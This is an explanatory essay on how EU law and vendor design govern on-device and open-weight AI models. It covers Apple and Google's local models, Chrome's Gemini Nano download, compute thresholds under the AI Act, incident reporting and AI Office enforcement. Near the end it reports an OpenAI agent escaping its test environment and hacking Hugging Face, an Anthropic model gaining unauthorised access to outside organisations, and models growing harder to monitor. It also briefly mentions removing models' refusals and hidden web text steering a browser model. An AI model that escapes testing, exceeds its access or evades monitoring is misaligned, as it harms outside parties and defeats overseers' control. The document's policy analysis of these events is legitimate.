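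Apple would usually learn what was sent to its on-device model only if somebody told it. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's forum, developers whose requests were wrongly blocked are asked to send in the prompt, along with their language and region if they're willing, because language and region affect the filters. Otherwise, a prompt to the on-device model stays on the device. But apps can now use the same framework to reach Apple's server models and outside models such as Claude, according to *What's New in Apple's Foundation Models Framework at WWDC 2026* (2026). Those requests go over the network to an endpoint, and the user may not notice the difference.

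### Gemini Nano on Android and in Chrome

Android apps can use Gemini Nano only through a system service called AICore, for tasks such as summarising an article, proofreading a message or answering a free-form prompt. According to Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Nano*, AICore holds the model, runs safety filters on inputs and outputs, and manages updates. AICore updates through Google's app store, jetstream.blog reports, so apps can get a newer model without any work by their developers.

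Google's AICore handles each request separately and keeps no record of the prompt or the answer. It has no direct internet access and fetches new models through a separate component whose code is public. This design has stayed the same for at least two years. Android Developers Blog (2024) described the same isolation and lack of records.

Google's *Terms & Privacy* for the toolkit that apps use to reach AICore promises that inputs and outputs stay off Google's servers, but says that the toolkit sends Google measurements of performance and use. Google's *Access to Experiment with Gemini Nano Program Additional Terms of Service* says that one purpose of similar measurements is to "detect misuse or abuse". They might reveal that an app calls the model thousands of times an hour, but not whether the app is using it to write fraudulent emails.

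Google's *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service* require developers to follow the company's policy on prohibited uses and bar them from trying to bypass the safety features. Developers also may not use the service in clinical practice or to give medical advice. A hospital that wants a local model for clinical work therefore has to use a different one, perhaps an open-weight model with no vendor's filters.

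Google's *The Prompt API* describes how websites can call Gemini Nano in Chrome. The computer needs at least 22 GB of free disk space, and either a graphics card with more than 4 GB of memory or a processor with four cores and 16 GB of memory. Chrome downloads the model the first time a site requests it. According to adsm-dev's *You can finally use the new Prompt API*, only Google's official version of the browser can do this. People who install Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Chrome, from a Linux distribution don't get the model. The weights are still stored as a file on the user's disk, so Google's restrictions probably work better against ordinary users than against someone willing to reverse-engineer the software.

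### The dispute over Chrome's 4 GB file

In May 2026, the computer scientist Alexander Hanff accused Google of putting that Gemini Nano file on people's computers without their consent. An Engadget reporter found the file in a normally hidden folder on their own Mac and agreed with Hanff that Chrome never asks for consent (*Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*). Google replied that the model supports security features without sending data to the cloud and that users can manage it in Chrome's settings, according to TechBriefly's *Chrome accused of downloading 4GB AI file without user* (2026).

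Chrome had been downloading the model for years, although some of the coverage made this sound new. Ars Technica's *Chrome's 4GB AI model isn't new* (2026) points this out and says Google had explained the download poorly. The Verge's *Chrome’s AI features may be hogging 4GB of your computer storage* (2026) adds that the download happens when certain AI features are on, and that the model is used for scam detection, writing help and other features.

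Both sides accept that Chrome downloads the file, but they disagree about whether a setting that people can switch off amounts to permission. Hanff believes the practice may break European privacy law. The EU's ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the person has asked for. It is arguable whether users have asked for a scam detector that comes with their browser. Hanff also wrote, in That Privacy Guy's *Google quietly removes on device AI privacy claim*, that Google had dropped a privacy statement from the setting's description. This is a fair reason to ask Google for an explanation, but it isn't evidence that Chrome had begun sending prompts anywhere.

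The dispute matters for safety because Google would use the same channel to replace a faulty model. If Chrome had to ask before every download, some people would refuse or ignore the request and keep the old version. Asking once for permission to install the model and its later corrections would address most of Hanff's complaint with little loss of safety.

### Which duties survive

Apple and Google can still enforce a usage policy against app developers, because they know who the developers are, can look at what their apps do, and can withdraw access to the model. If a developer built a tool for writing fraudulent bank emails, either company could act. It is much harder to enforce the policy against a person who writes one such email in an ordinary writing app, because only that person knows about it.

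The built-in model can also still refuse requests, and its refusals are harder to get around than those of a downloaded open-weight model because the user can't simply switch to a copy without the filters. But the filters can't detect a pattern across requests, as a hosted service might. AICore handles each request separately, so forty versions of the bank email could each pass.

The models are weak, which limits the damage they can do. In 2025 Apple advised developers against using its 3-billion-parameter model for code, arithmetic or facts they hadn't checked. Nobody planning the kind of automated break-in the NCSC described would choose even the better 2026 models, but those models can still easily produce the bank email.

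Apple and Google have given up monitoring in exchange for privacy, but they didn't have to. According to a technical analysis by Xusheng Li, cited in *Models on Device, Governance in the Cloud*, Microsoft's Paint generates images on the user's own computer but first sends each prompt to Microsoft for approval. Microsoft states in its instructions that the feature requires an account and an internet connection, and that violations can lead to a ban. A vendor can therefore run the model on the device and still keep nearly all the oversight of a hosted service, but the user loses confidentiality and offline use.

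The same article concludes that no large consumer vendor has given up cloud control of its on-device AI. That seems too strong for text features, because Gemini Nano's filters run on the phone and Google's control consists mostly of choosing which model and filters to send there.

Without monitoring, incident reporting depends on complaints. Developers can report problems to Apple, and Apple suggests that they collect feedback from their own users. This works when the model gives someone a dangerous recipe, because that person has a reason to complain, but not when it helps a thief write a scam email. The complaints on Apple's forum are mostly about filters that block too much, so a company guided by complaints alone would tend to loosen its filters.

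Of the safeguards that assume a provider runs the model, correction after release works best for models built into phones and browsers. Apple and Google can change the model, tighten the filters or switch off a feature on devices they have already sold, which the publisher of an open-weight model can't do. These updates take longer than a change on a server because the device must be online and have room for the download, and very old phones may never receive them.

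### Checking content on the device

A vendor could restore some monitoring without reading everyone's prompts. The filters already examine each request, so the vendor could have them report the worst ones. Apple tried something similar with photographs.

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to find images of child sexual abuse among photos that people uploaded to iCloud, its storage service. Before each upload, the phone would reduce the photo to a hash, a short code that stays the same if someone resizes or recompresses the picture. The phone would compare this hash with those of known abuse images and attach the encrypted result to the upload. Apple could read the results only after an account had about 30 matches. Its staff would then check low-resolution copies of the photos, and if the matches were real, they would close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing &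 Exploited Children in the US. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

The plan had serious arguments in its favor. It would have searched only for images that child-protection groups had already identified, and Apple would have learned nothing about anyone's other photos. Companies that scan photos on their servers must be able to read all of them, but checking on the phone could have let Apple fully encrypt its customers' photos and still detect people who collected abuse images.

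Within two weeks, programmers had extracted the hashing software from Apple's operating system and exposed a fault in it by producing different pictures with the same hash. Apple answered that the extracted software wasn't the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch such false matches.

The more important objection was that the system would look for any image on its list. A government could demand that Apple add hashes of political images, and users would have no way to find out. Apple promised to refuse such demands and to use only hashes supplied by groups in at least two countries, but a law could override those promises. Apple paused the plan in September 2021. That autumn, fourteen security researchers, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, argued that scanning on the device creates dangers for everyone and that criminals can still evade it. Apple abandoned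 the plan in December 2022, the same month it began to offer full encryption for iCloud photos, and later said that scanning for one kind of content opens the way to bulk surveillance.

Reporting prompts would be harder to justify than reporting photos. There is no list of known criminal prompts to match against, so a filter has to interpret the words, and it can get them wrong, as the filter that blocked a question about a snooker player did. A mistaken report is also worse than a mistaken refusal, which only leaves the user without an answer, because it lets a stranger read something private. If people sent such models a billion requests a day and the filter wrongly reported one in 100,000, it would expose 10,000 innocent requests daily. Anyone with something to hide could avoid being reported by downloading an open-weight model that doesn't report prompts.

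Apple kept another part of its 2021 announcement. On children's accounts, the phone checks pictures in Messages for nudity, blurs any that contain it and offers a warning. Apple dropped its plan to notify the parents of children under 13. It now lets other apps use a similar detector, but its developer agreement forbids them to send the result off the device. So Apple will have the phone check content and block it or warn about it, but not report the owner to anyone else.

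This seems like the right limit for language models too, though a vendor could perhaps also collect anonymous counts of how often its filters block each type of request. A sudden change in those counts might show that a new way around the filters was spreading, without anyone having to see a prompt.

### Two EU laws about products

Two recent EU laws treat software as a product, like a household appliance, and put duties on the company that makes it. Those duties don't depend on the company seeing users' prompts.

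The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. This includes phones, browsers and apps, but mostly excludes purely hosted chatbots. Its main requirements apply from December 2027 and include providing security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send more detail within 72. The same deadlines apply to severe incidents that affect the product's security.

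This restores incident reporting for vendor-managed models, but only for attacks on the user. If attackers are using hidden text on a web page to make a browser's model leak people's private messages, and Google finds out, Google would probably have to report it. The reporting duty doesn't cover a thief who gets the model on his own phone to write the bank email. The act counts a flaw as exploited only when someone uses it without the permission of the system's owner, and the thief owns the phone.

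The act has lighter rules for open-source software. It places no duties on volunteers who contribute code to someone else's project, or on people who publish free software outside any commercial activity. "Stewards", organisations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use, have some duties, but fewer than ordinary manufacturers. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited flaws to the extent that it is involved in development, but regulators can't fine it. Hugging Face, which employs the core team behind llama.cpp, might be a steward for that program, or a manufacturer if it makes money from it in the way the act describes. It is also unclear whether the act covers a file of weights, since it defines software as computer code.

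Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person seeking compensation must prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive expressly covers software and AI systems, whether they run on a device or on a server, so moving a model onto a phone does not change whether this liability applies. EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

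In Apple's allergy example, if a cooking app told someone with a nut allergy that a recipe was safe and they became ill, they could sue the app's developer. They might also sue Apple if the fault lay in its model. The victim of the bank email would get nothing under the directive, because it covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss.

Control over updates increases a manufacturer's liability. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect didn't exist when it sold the product, but it loses that defence if the defect comes from an update it controls or from its failure to provide an update needed for safety. Because Apple and Google can correct their models after sale, they take on a continuing liability. Claimants may still struggle to find evidence. A court can order a company to disclose what it has, but neither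 company has a log of on-device prompts, and the best record may be a screenshot on the user's phone.

Free software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product answers for it. When no server is involved, the two laws reach people roughly as follows:

| | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Apple or Google, for a built-in model | Must report exploited flaws and severe incidents | Liable for defects, including those from a missing safety update |
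| Company selling an app with an open-weight model inside | Same duties, for the whole app | Liable for the app, including the model |
| Organisation maintaining free software for running models | Steward's duties without fines, or full duties if it acts as a manufacturer | Exempt if it acts outside commercial activity |
| Developer publishing weights for download | Unclear, since weights may not be software | Depends on whether the release is commercial and the weights count as a product |
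| Person running a model at home | No duties | Not liable as a manufacturer |

The hardest case in the table is a company that gives weights away to win customers for its paid services. Courts will have to decide whether that business purpose makes a free release commercial.

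## The EU AI Act applied to a downloadable model

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, explicitly covers AI models, though it may be unclear whether a file of weights counts as software. Most of its duties for models fall on the provider, which Article 3 defines as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A company that puts weights online for Europeans to download is therefore a provider, as is one that sells answers from a server.

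A provider's duties depend mainly on how much computing it used to train the model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that needs a server or an unusually expensive desktop, is above the main training-compute threshold. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B is also open-weight but falls below the threshold, and it runs on an ordinary laptop.

### Two models and two thresholds

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm that comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds this threshold. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of training text, so Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the model's 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens.

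A much lower threshold decides which models count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain whom these rules cover. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), the test is more than 10^23 training operations and an ability to generate language, images or video. Qwen3-8B is well above that threshold. Even the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, small enough for almost any phone, used about 1.3 × 10^23 operations.

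The table applies the same arithmetic to four open-weight models. The last column uses Epoch AI's figure of 0.54 bytes per parameter for 4-bit weights.

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Size of weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 219 GB |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.8 billion | 36 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 | 18 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion, 37 billion in use at a time | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 362 GB |
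| Qwen3-8B | 8.2 billion | 36 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | 4.4 GB |

So the heaviest duties apply to a model that few people can run at home, while models that almost anyone can run have the lightest. Legislators roughly intended this, since they were worried about the most capable models. But training compute is an imperfect measure of ability. Training DeepSeek-V3, the basis of DeepSeek-R1, took only a third of the threshold compute because the model uses a small part of its weights for each token. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business site, puts the threshold for Chinese models at 70 billion parameters, but the Act's presumption depends on the number of training operations, not the number of parameters.

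The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert from the Act's panel of scientists can lead to such a designation.

Qwen3-32B fits on a gaming card and already reaches 71 per cent of the threshold. A model with 40 billion parameters, the most that Epoch AI thinks an RTX 5090 can run, would cross it if trained on about 42 trillion tokens. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice for such models wrote that they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but that the threshold might catch hundreds of models within a few years. They urged the Commission to consider raising the threshold or to give providers a quick way to contest the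 presumption. Either change would probably keep gaming-card models under the lighter rules.

Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-8B came out before 2 August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began, so Article 111 gives Meta and Alibaba until 2 August 2027 to comply. The duties below would apply immediately if the companies released the same models today.

### Before release, and the open-source exemption

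Article 53 requires the provider of any general-purpose model to write technical documentation for regulators, give useful information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

The open-source exemption frees a provider from the duties to write documentation, give information to other companies and appoint a representative. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* says that making money from the model disqualifies it, for example by charging for commercial use or by collecting personal data in exchange for access.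 Qwen3-8B has a standard open-source licence and should qualify. Llama's licence makes very large companies ask Meta for permission, so it would probably not qualify, whether or not the model poses a systemic risk.

The exemption leaves the copyright policy and training summary requirements in place because published weights, which anyone can examine, don't show which books or websites a company trained on.

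The exemption for open models does not apply to a model with systemic risk. The Act's recitals, which explain its reasoning, state that openness isn't a sufficient reason to excuse such a model. Recital 112 adds that making an open model comply with the law may be harder after its release. The drafters therefore considered downloadable models and chose to require more of the provider before release. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of knowing that it will, which can be months before anyone can download it. Article 55 adds four more duties.

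| Duty | Article | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen3-8B | Does the provider need to see requests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for regulators | 53 | Yes | Exempt | No |
| Information for companies building on the model | 53 | Yes | Exempt | No |
| Copyright policy | 53 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public summary of training data | 53 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Representative in the EU | 54 | Yes | Exempt | No |
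| Notice to the Commission | 52 | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluation, including attempts to break the safeguards | 55 | Yes | No | No |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | 55 | Yes | No | It helps after release |
| Tracking and reporting serious incidents | 55 | Yes | No | It helps a great deal |
| Protecting the model against theft | 55 | Yes, until release | No | No |

### What the Code of Practice requires when others run the model

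*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, expands the few lines of Article 55 into ten detailed commitments. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused, so the Code is only a standard to compare Llama against. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, how it does so.

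A signatory must assess a model's systemic risks before release and may go ahead only if it judges them acceptable. It must also give the AI Office a report with its reasons, normally by the day of release. The Code requires safeguards that can withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, such as training the model further to undo its refusals or tricking it with carefully worded prompts. The safeguards should also suit how the company distributes the model. A company that publishes weights can't rely on filters or account bans, and it can't rely heavily on refusal training that others can easily remove.

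The Code's glossary makes this stricter because, when a company assesses systemic risk, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including those with few or no safeguards. A signatory releasing open weights should therefore test a copy with the safeguards removed as well as the version it intends to publish. This answers much of the objection that testing a model with its safeguards on is a poor guide to what happens once someone removes them. If the copy without safeguards is too dangerous, the company can, for instance, remove hazardous material from the training data or keep the weights private at first, both of which the Code lists as examples of safety measures.

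The duty to protect a model's weights against theft ends once the weights are public. It also doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one people can already download.

After release, signatories must monitor their models. The Code suggests eleven methods, only one of which is logging inputs and outputs in a way that protects privacy. Others include collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels and rewards for finding faults, and searching code repositories, known malware and social media for signs of how people use the model. A signatory that also runs the model in its own products must monitor it there. The Code does not require a company to monitor copies that other people run, which would be impossible.

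Searching public sources could work fairly well for abuse that leaves public traces, such as a popular hacking tool built around the model, but it would almost never catch the bank email. Open weights do make monitoring by outside researchers easier. Signatories must give these researchers access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and publishing the weights is one way to do that.

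The glossary also limits monitoring to the time between a model's release and its retirement from the market. That makes sense for a hosted model, because people can't use it after the company turns it off. But if Meta signed the Code and then stopped offering Llama 3.1 405B, its monitoring duty would end while thousands of copies might still be running. Older models are usually less dangerous, but the duty would end regardless of how many people still used the model.

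The rules on correcting a model have a similar weakness. If a signatory finds that the risks are no longer acceptable, it may have to add safeguards, restrict the licence, or withdraw or recall the model. Meta could take down its download page within minutes, but it could only ask people to delete the copies they already have.

### When the reporting deadline starts

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and gives no number of days. The Code does:

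| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline for the initial report runs from when the signatory becomes "aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". The signatory must also report when it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was the cause. It must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

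Suppose attackers run an open-weight model with systemic risk on their own server and break into a hospital's network on 1 March. The hospital finds the intrusion two days later but can't tell which model the attackers used. In May the police seize the server, find the weights and some saved sessions, and tell the model's developer on 22 May. If the developer has signed the Code, its report is due by 27 May, nearly three months after the attack. If the police never find the server, the developer may never have to report anything.

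The same rule applies to a hosted model, but a hosting provider might have noticed the attack on 1 March, or searched its logs once the hospital published details of the intrusion. The provider of a downloadable model has no such logs, so it has to learn of the attack from others, and the evidence must point to a particular model. Text and code don't usually show which model wrote them, and attackers have little reason to disclose it.

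Under the Code, a company probably cannot avoid reporting by taking care not to find out about incidents. The Code requires signatories to review sources such as police reports, news and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report problems. A signatory that reviewed no sources would break that commitment even if it never missed a reporting deadline. It is less clear how much evidence a company needs before it counts as aware of an incident. For example, an anonymous post boasting of an attack with Llama might or might not create a reasonable suspicion. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* also finds that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open.

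Samwald and colleagues recognised that evidence disappears, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that providers must therefore start tracking information before an incident happens. This is a strong argument for keeping logs of a hosted service, but the provider of an open-weight model may be able to do little more than keep the complaints and news reports that come in.

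A company can still file a valid report without logs. The first report includes the dates, the harm, the model and the known chain of events, all "to the best of their knowledge". The prompts come later, in an analysis of the cause, and the company can record that it doesn't have them. The AI Office would learn of the incident, but might not learn how the attackers got the model to help.

All of this applies only to models with systemic risk. Alibaba has no duty under Article 55 to report what people do with Qwen3-8B, even if it learns of a death. The EU decided not to impose an incident-reporting duty on the providers of the models that people mostly run at home.

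### When a fine-tune creates a new provider

People who download open weights often fine-tune them, which means training the model a little further on their own examples. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that they may become providers if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the guidelines, the Commission generally presumes such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

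Suppose a small company trains Qwen3-8B on 10,000 customer emails of about 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, for a total of about 30 million tokens.

| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| The company's fine-tune | 6 × 8.2 billion × 30 million | 1.5 × 10^18 |
| Alibaba's original training | 6 × 8.2 billion × 36 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| One third of the original | | 5.9 × 10^23 |

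The company used about one 400,000th of the computing that would make it a provider. It would need to train on another 12 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. If it couldn't find out or estimate how much computing Alibaba had used, the threshold under the guidelines would be a third of 10^23 operations, and the fine-tune would still be more than 20,000 times too small.

A modifier that did cross the threshold would have to provide documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary, but only for its own changes. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes an exception: someone who modifies a systemic-risk model to this extent takes on all the systemic-risk duties. Reaching the threshold with Llama 3.1 405B would require training on more than 5 trillion tokens. The rule applies only to outside modifiers. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025),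 further training by the original developer never creates a new model, so Meta can't avoid its responsibilities by releasing a slightly different Llama.

The Commission had a reasonable motive for setting the threshold so high. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a spokesperson points out that many European businesses only adapt existing models and shouldn't bear every duty for a small change. A much lower threshold would turn thousands of hobbyists and small firms into providers, and they would produce more paperwork than the AI Office would have time to read.

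But the test measures how much compute a modification uses, and removing a model's refusals, the change that matters most for safety, takes very little. A gaming card running at 10^14 operations a second performs about 4 × 10^17 in an hour, and an hour was enough to remove Llama 2's refusals. Some methods edit the weights with almost no training. Anyone who publishes a model with its refusals removed is therefore far below the threshold.

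Someone who removes a model's safeguards might count as a provider even without passing the one-third mark. Orrick describes the one-third test as an indicative criterion, and Technology's Legal Edge reports that the Commission will judge significant changes case by case. One could argue that removing the safeguards from a systemic-risk model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computing it takes. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they pass the one-third mark. A hobbyist who uploads a stripped model also may not be acting commercially, which the Act's definition of supplying something on the market requires. It therefore makes more sense to rely on the original developer's duty to plan for stripped copies than to pursue the people who make them.

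### App makers, employers and people at home

A developer that puts Qwen3-8B inside a chatbot app becomes the provider of an AI system, which is the Act's term for a working product rather than the model inside it. The developer must tell people they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious, and must not build anything the Act prohibits, such as the nudification apps it has banned since 2 December 2026. The developer normally has no duties for the model itself.

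The guidelines make an exception for models whose developers clearly exclude the EU. If a company forbids use of its model on the EU market and an app developer builds it into a product sold there anyway, the app developer counts as the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties. A foreign company can therefore use its licence to avoid the Act. Meta's licence for Llama 4 may not be a complete exclusion, because it withholds rights from people and companies based in the EU but allows Europeans to use products that others have built on the model.

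**High-risk uses.** Some uses carry much heavier duties, whatever the size of the model. Suppose a recruitment agency ranks job applicants with an app that runs Qwen3-8B on an office laptop. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the app developer's duties include building in automatic logging. Articles 19 and 26 require the developer and the agency to each keep any logs under their control for at least six months. The agency has this duty because it is a deployer, meaning someone who uses an AI system under their own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. Because the app runs on the laptop, the agency has the logs, whereas the developer would probably have them if the app ran on a server.

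This monitoring duty still works when the model runs on local hardware, because the law makes whoever holds the records responsible for keeping them. If the agency discovers a serious incident, it must also tell the app developer, who must report it to the authorities. If the agency sets up an ordinary open model to rank applicants instead of using the special app, it may itself become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all of a provider's duties.

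Compliance with these rules is hard to check, because an agency could delete its logs or never admit that it used AI, and an inspector would have to visit to find out. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the rules also don't apply until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. National authorities will do most of the enforcement, and many were late to prepare. Only eight member states had told the Commission about their central contact points by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

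Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as AI-generated in a form that software can detect. This duty began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Open-source systems are not exempt, according to Huxiu's commentary.

The Act's duty to mark AI-generated output applies to systems, not models, which leaves a gap when users combine a model and an interface themselves. Alibaba publishes weights without an interface, and LM Studio is an interface that comes without Alibaba's weights, so the system exists only once the user loads the weights into LM Studio. The Act doesn't clearly make anyone responsible for marking that system's output, and a user who controls the software can usually remove the step that adds the mark. An app developer who ships the model and interface together does have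 the duty, and most of the app's customers will never try to bypass the marking.

A person who runs a model for personal, non-professional purposes isn't a deployer under the AI Act, and Article 2 also exempts them from deployers' duties. They don't have to keep logs, and they can make a deepfake to amuse their friends without the label a company would have to add. The exclusion depends on the purpose of the use, so a lawyer who uses the same laptop to draft a client's contract, even at home, is a deployer, though drafting contracts brings few duties.

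A thief who makes a living from fraud would have trouble claiming that writing the bank email was a personal, non-professional activity. This makes little difference, because the Act gives deployers no general duty to behave lawfully. Fraud is already a crime and can be prosecuted without the Act.

### Duties that attach at release

Sokhansanj includes the Act among the laws that assume models run in data centres. A defender of the Act could reply that it regulates placing a model on the market, which happens whether people then use the model through an endpoint or on a laptop. Most of its duties for models do not depend on the provider seeing users' requests.

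This is largely right as an account of the text. Only two of the ten duties in the earlier table become harder when others run the model. The Code covers fine-tuning attacks, and companies that follow it should judge a model by the version with its safeguards removed. A provider of open weights could comply fully with the Act without seeing users' prompts.

Tracking incidents and reassessing risk after release are the duties that deal with harm nobody predicted. The Act does not impose them on smaller models, which is sensible only while those models stay much less dangerous than the frontier. If gaming cards can run models that match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, then abilities that once justified the full set of duties will arrive on home computers in models with almost none. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as subject to the full duties in such cases,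 but it would have to do so before release for the designation to do much good.

Relying on release creates a second problem, because a developer can use a powerful model internally for months without placing it on the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), another legal commentary, calls this a structural gap, since the Act excludes models used for research and development before release. The Act's reliance on release allows it to apply to downloaded models, but also makes it uncertain how far it applies to unreleased ones, which are the subject of the AI Office's first prominent cases.

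### The AI Office since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and require a company to fix problems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and apply wherever the company is based. Refusing to answer a request for information is itself punishable, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

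The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents foreign AI companies in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of a model after release.

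A company with open weights would find the question about monitoring hardest to answer. It could describe its searches of forums and malware collections, but it would have no figures for misuse. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The recipients may therefore have included Chinese developers of open-weight models, but she declined to name them.

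The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, writing to those that hadn't published their training summaries or hadn't answered earlier informal questions. Open-source providers must publish these summaries too, so the AI Office has probably had most of its contact with developers of small open models through these requests. The requests concern authors' rights more than safety, but they show which companies reply.

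The cases that have attracted attention happened during the summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, and some lawyers think the research exemption excludes it. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked both companies in November for more detail, including about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

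In September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. By late November the Commission was still collecting information, and the public record showed no fine, no recall and no case against a named open-weight developer outside the EU.

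A staff shortage may be part of the reason. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people in July. The drafters of the Code had recommended expanding the AI safety unit to 100, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A small team would also naturally start with the companies whose agents have just broken into other people's computers.

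Open weights make part of the AI Office's work easier. Rules in force since 10 August set out how a company must give the Office access to a closed model, but the Office can download an open one and test it with or without the safeguards. Checking whether training used more than 10^25 operations is harder. The files show the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens, so the Office mostly has to rely on what the developer reports. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, ask the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims.

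Suppose the AI Office tested a new Chinese open-weight model, found a serious risk and ordered its developer to withdraw it. A developer with European customers, such as Alibaba, would have a strong reason to comply. Huxiu reports that the German engineering group Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into industrial software. Siemens has its own legal duties and a reputation to protect, so it would presumably stop using a withdrawn model too. A developer with no European business could ignore a fine, and it wouldn't have appointed an EU representative unless it already meant to cooperate. Whatever the developer did, everyone who had downloaded the weights would still have them.

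## Bans on nudification apps and on possessing image generators made for abuse

Most of the AI Act's duties fall on whoever releases a model or builds it into a product. On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply a ban that also covers some users. It concerns AI that produces child sexual abuse material, and "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photo of someone into a realistic fake nude. Britain has passed a law that goes further on child abuse material, making it a crime simply to have an AI tool built to produce it. Both laws matter for on-device AI because someone with an image model on a home computer can make these pictures without any company knowing.

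### What the EU prohibits

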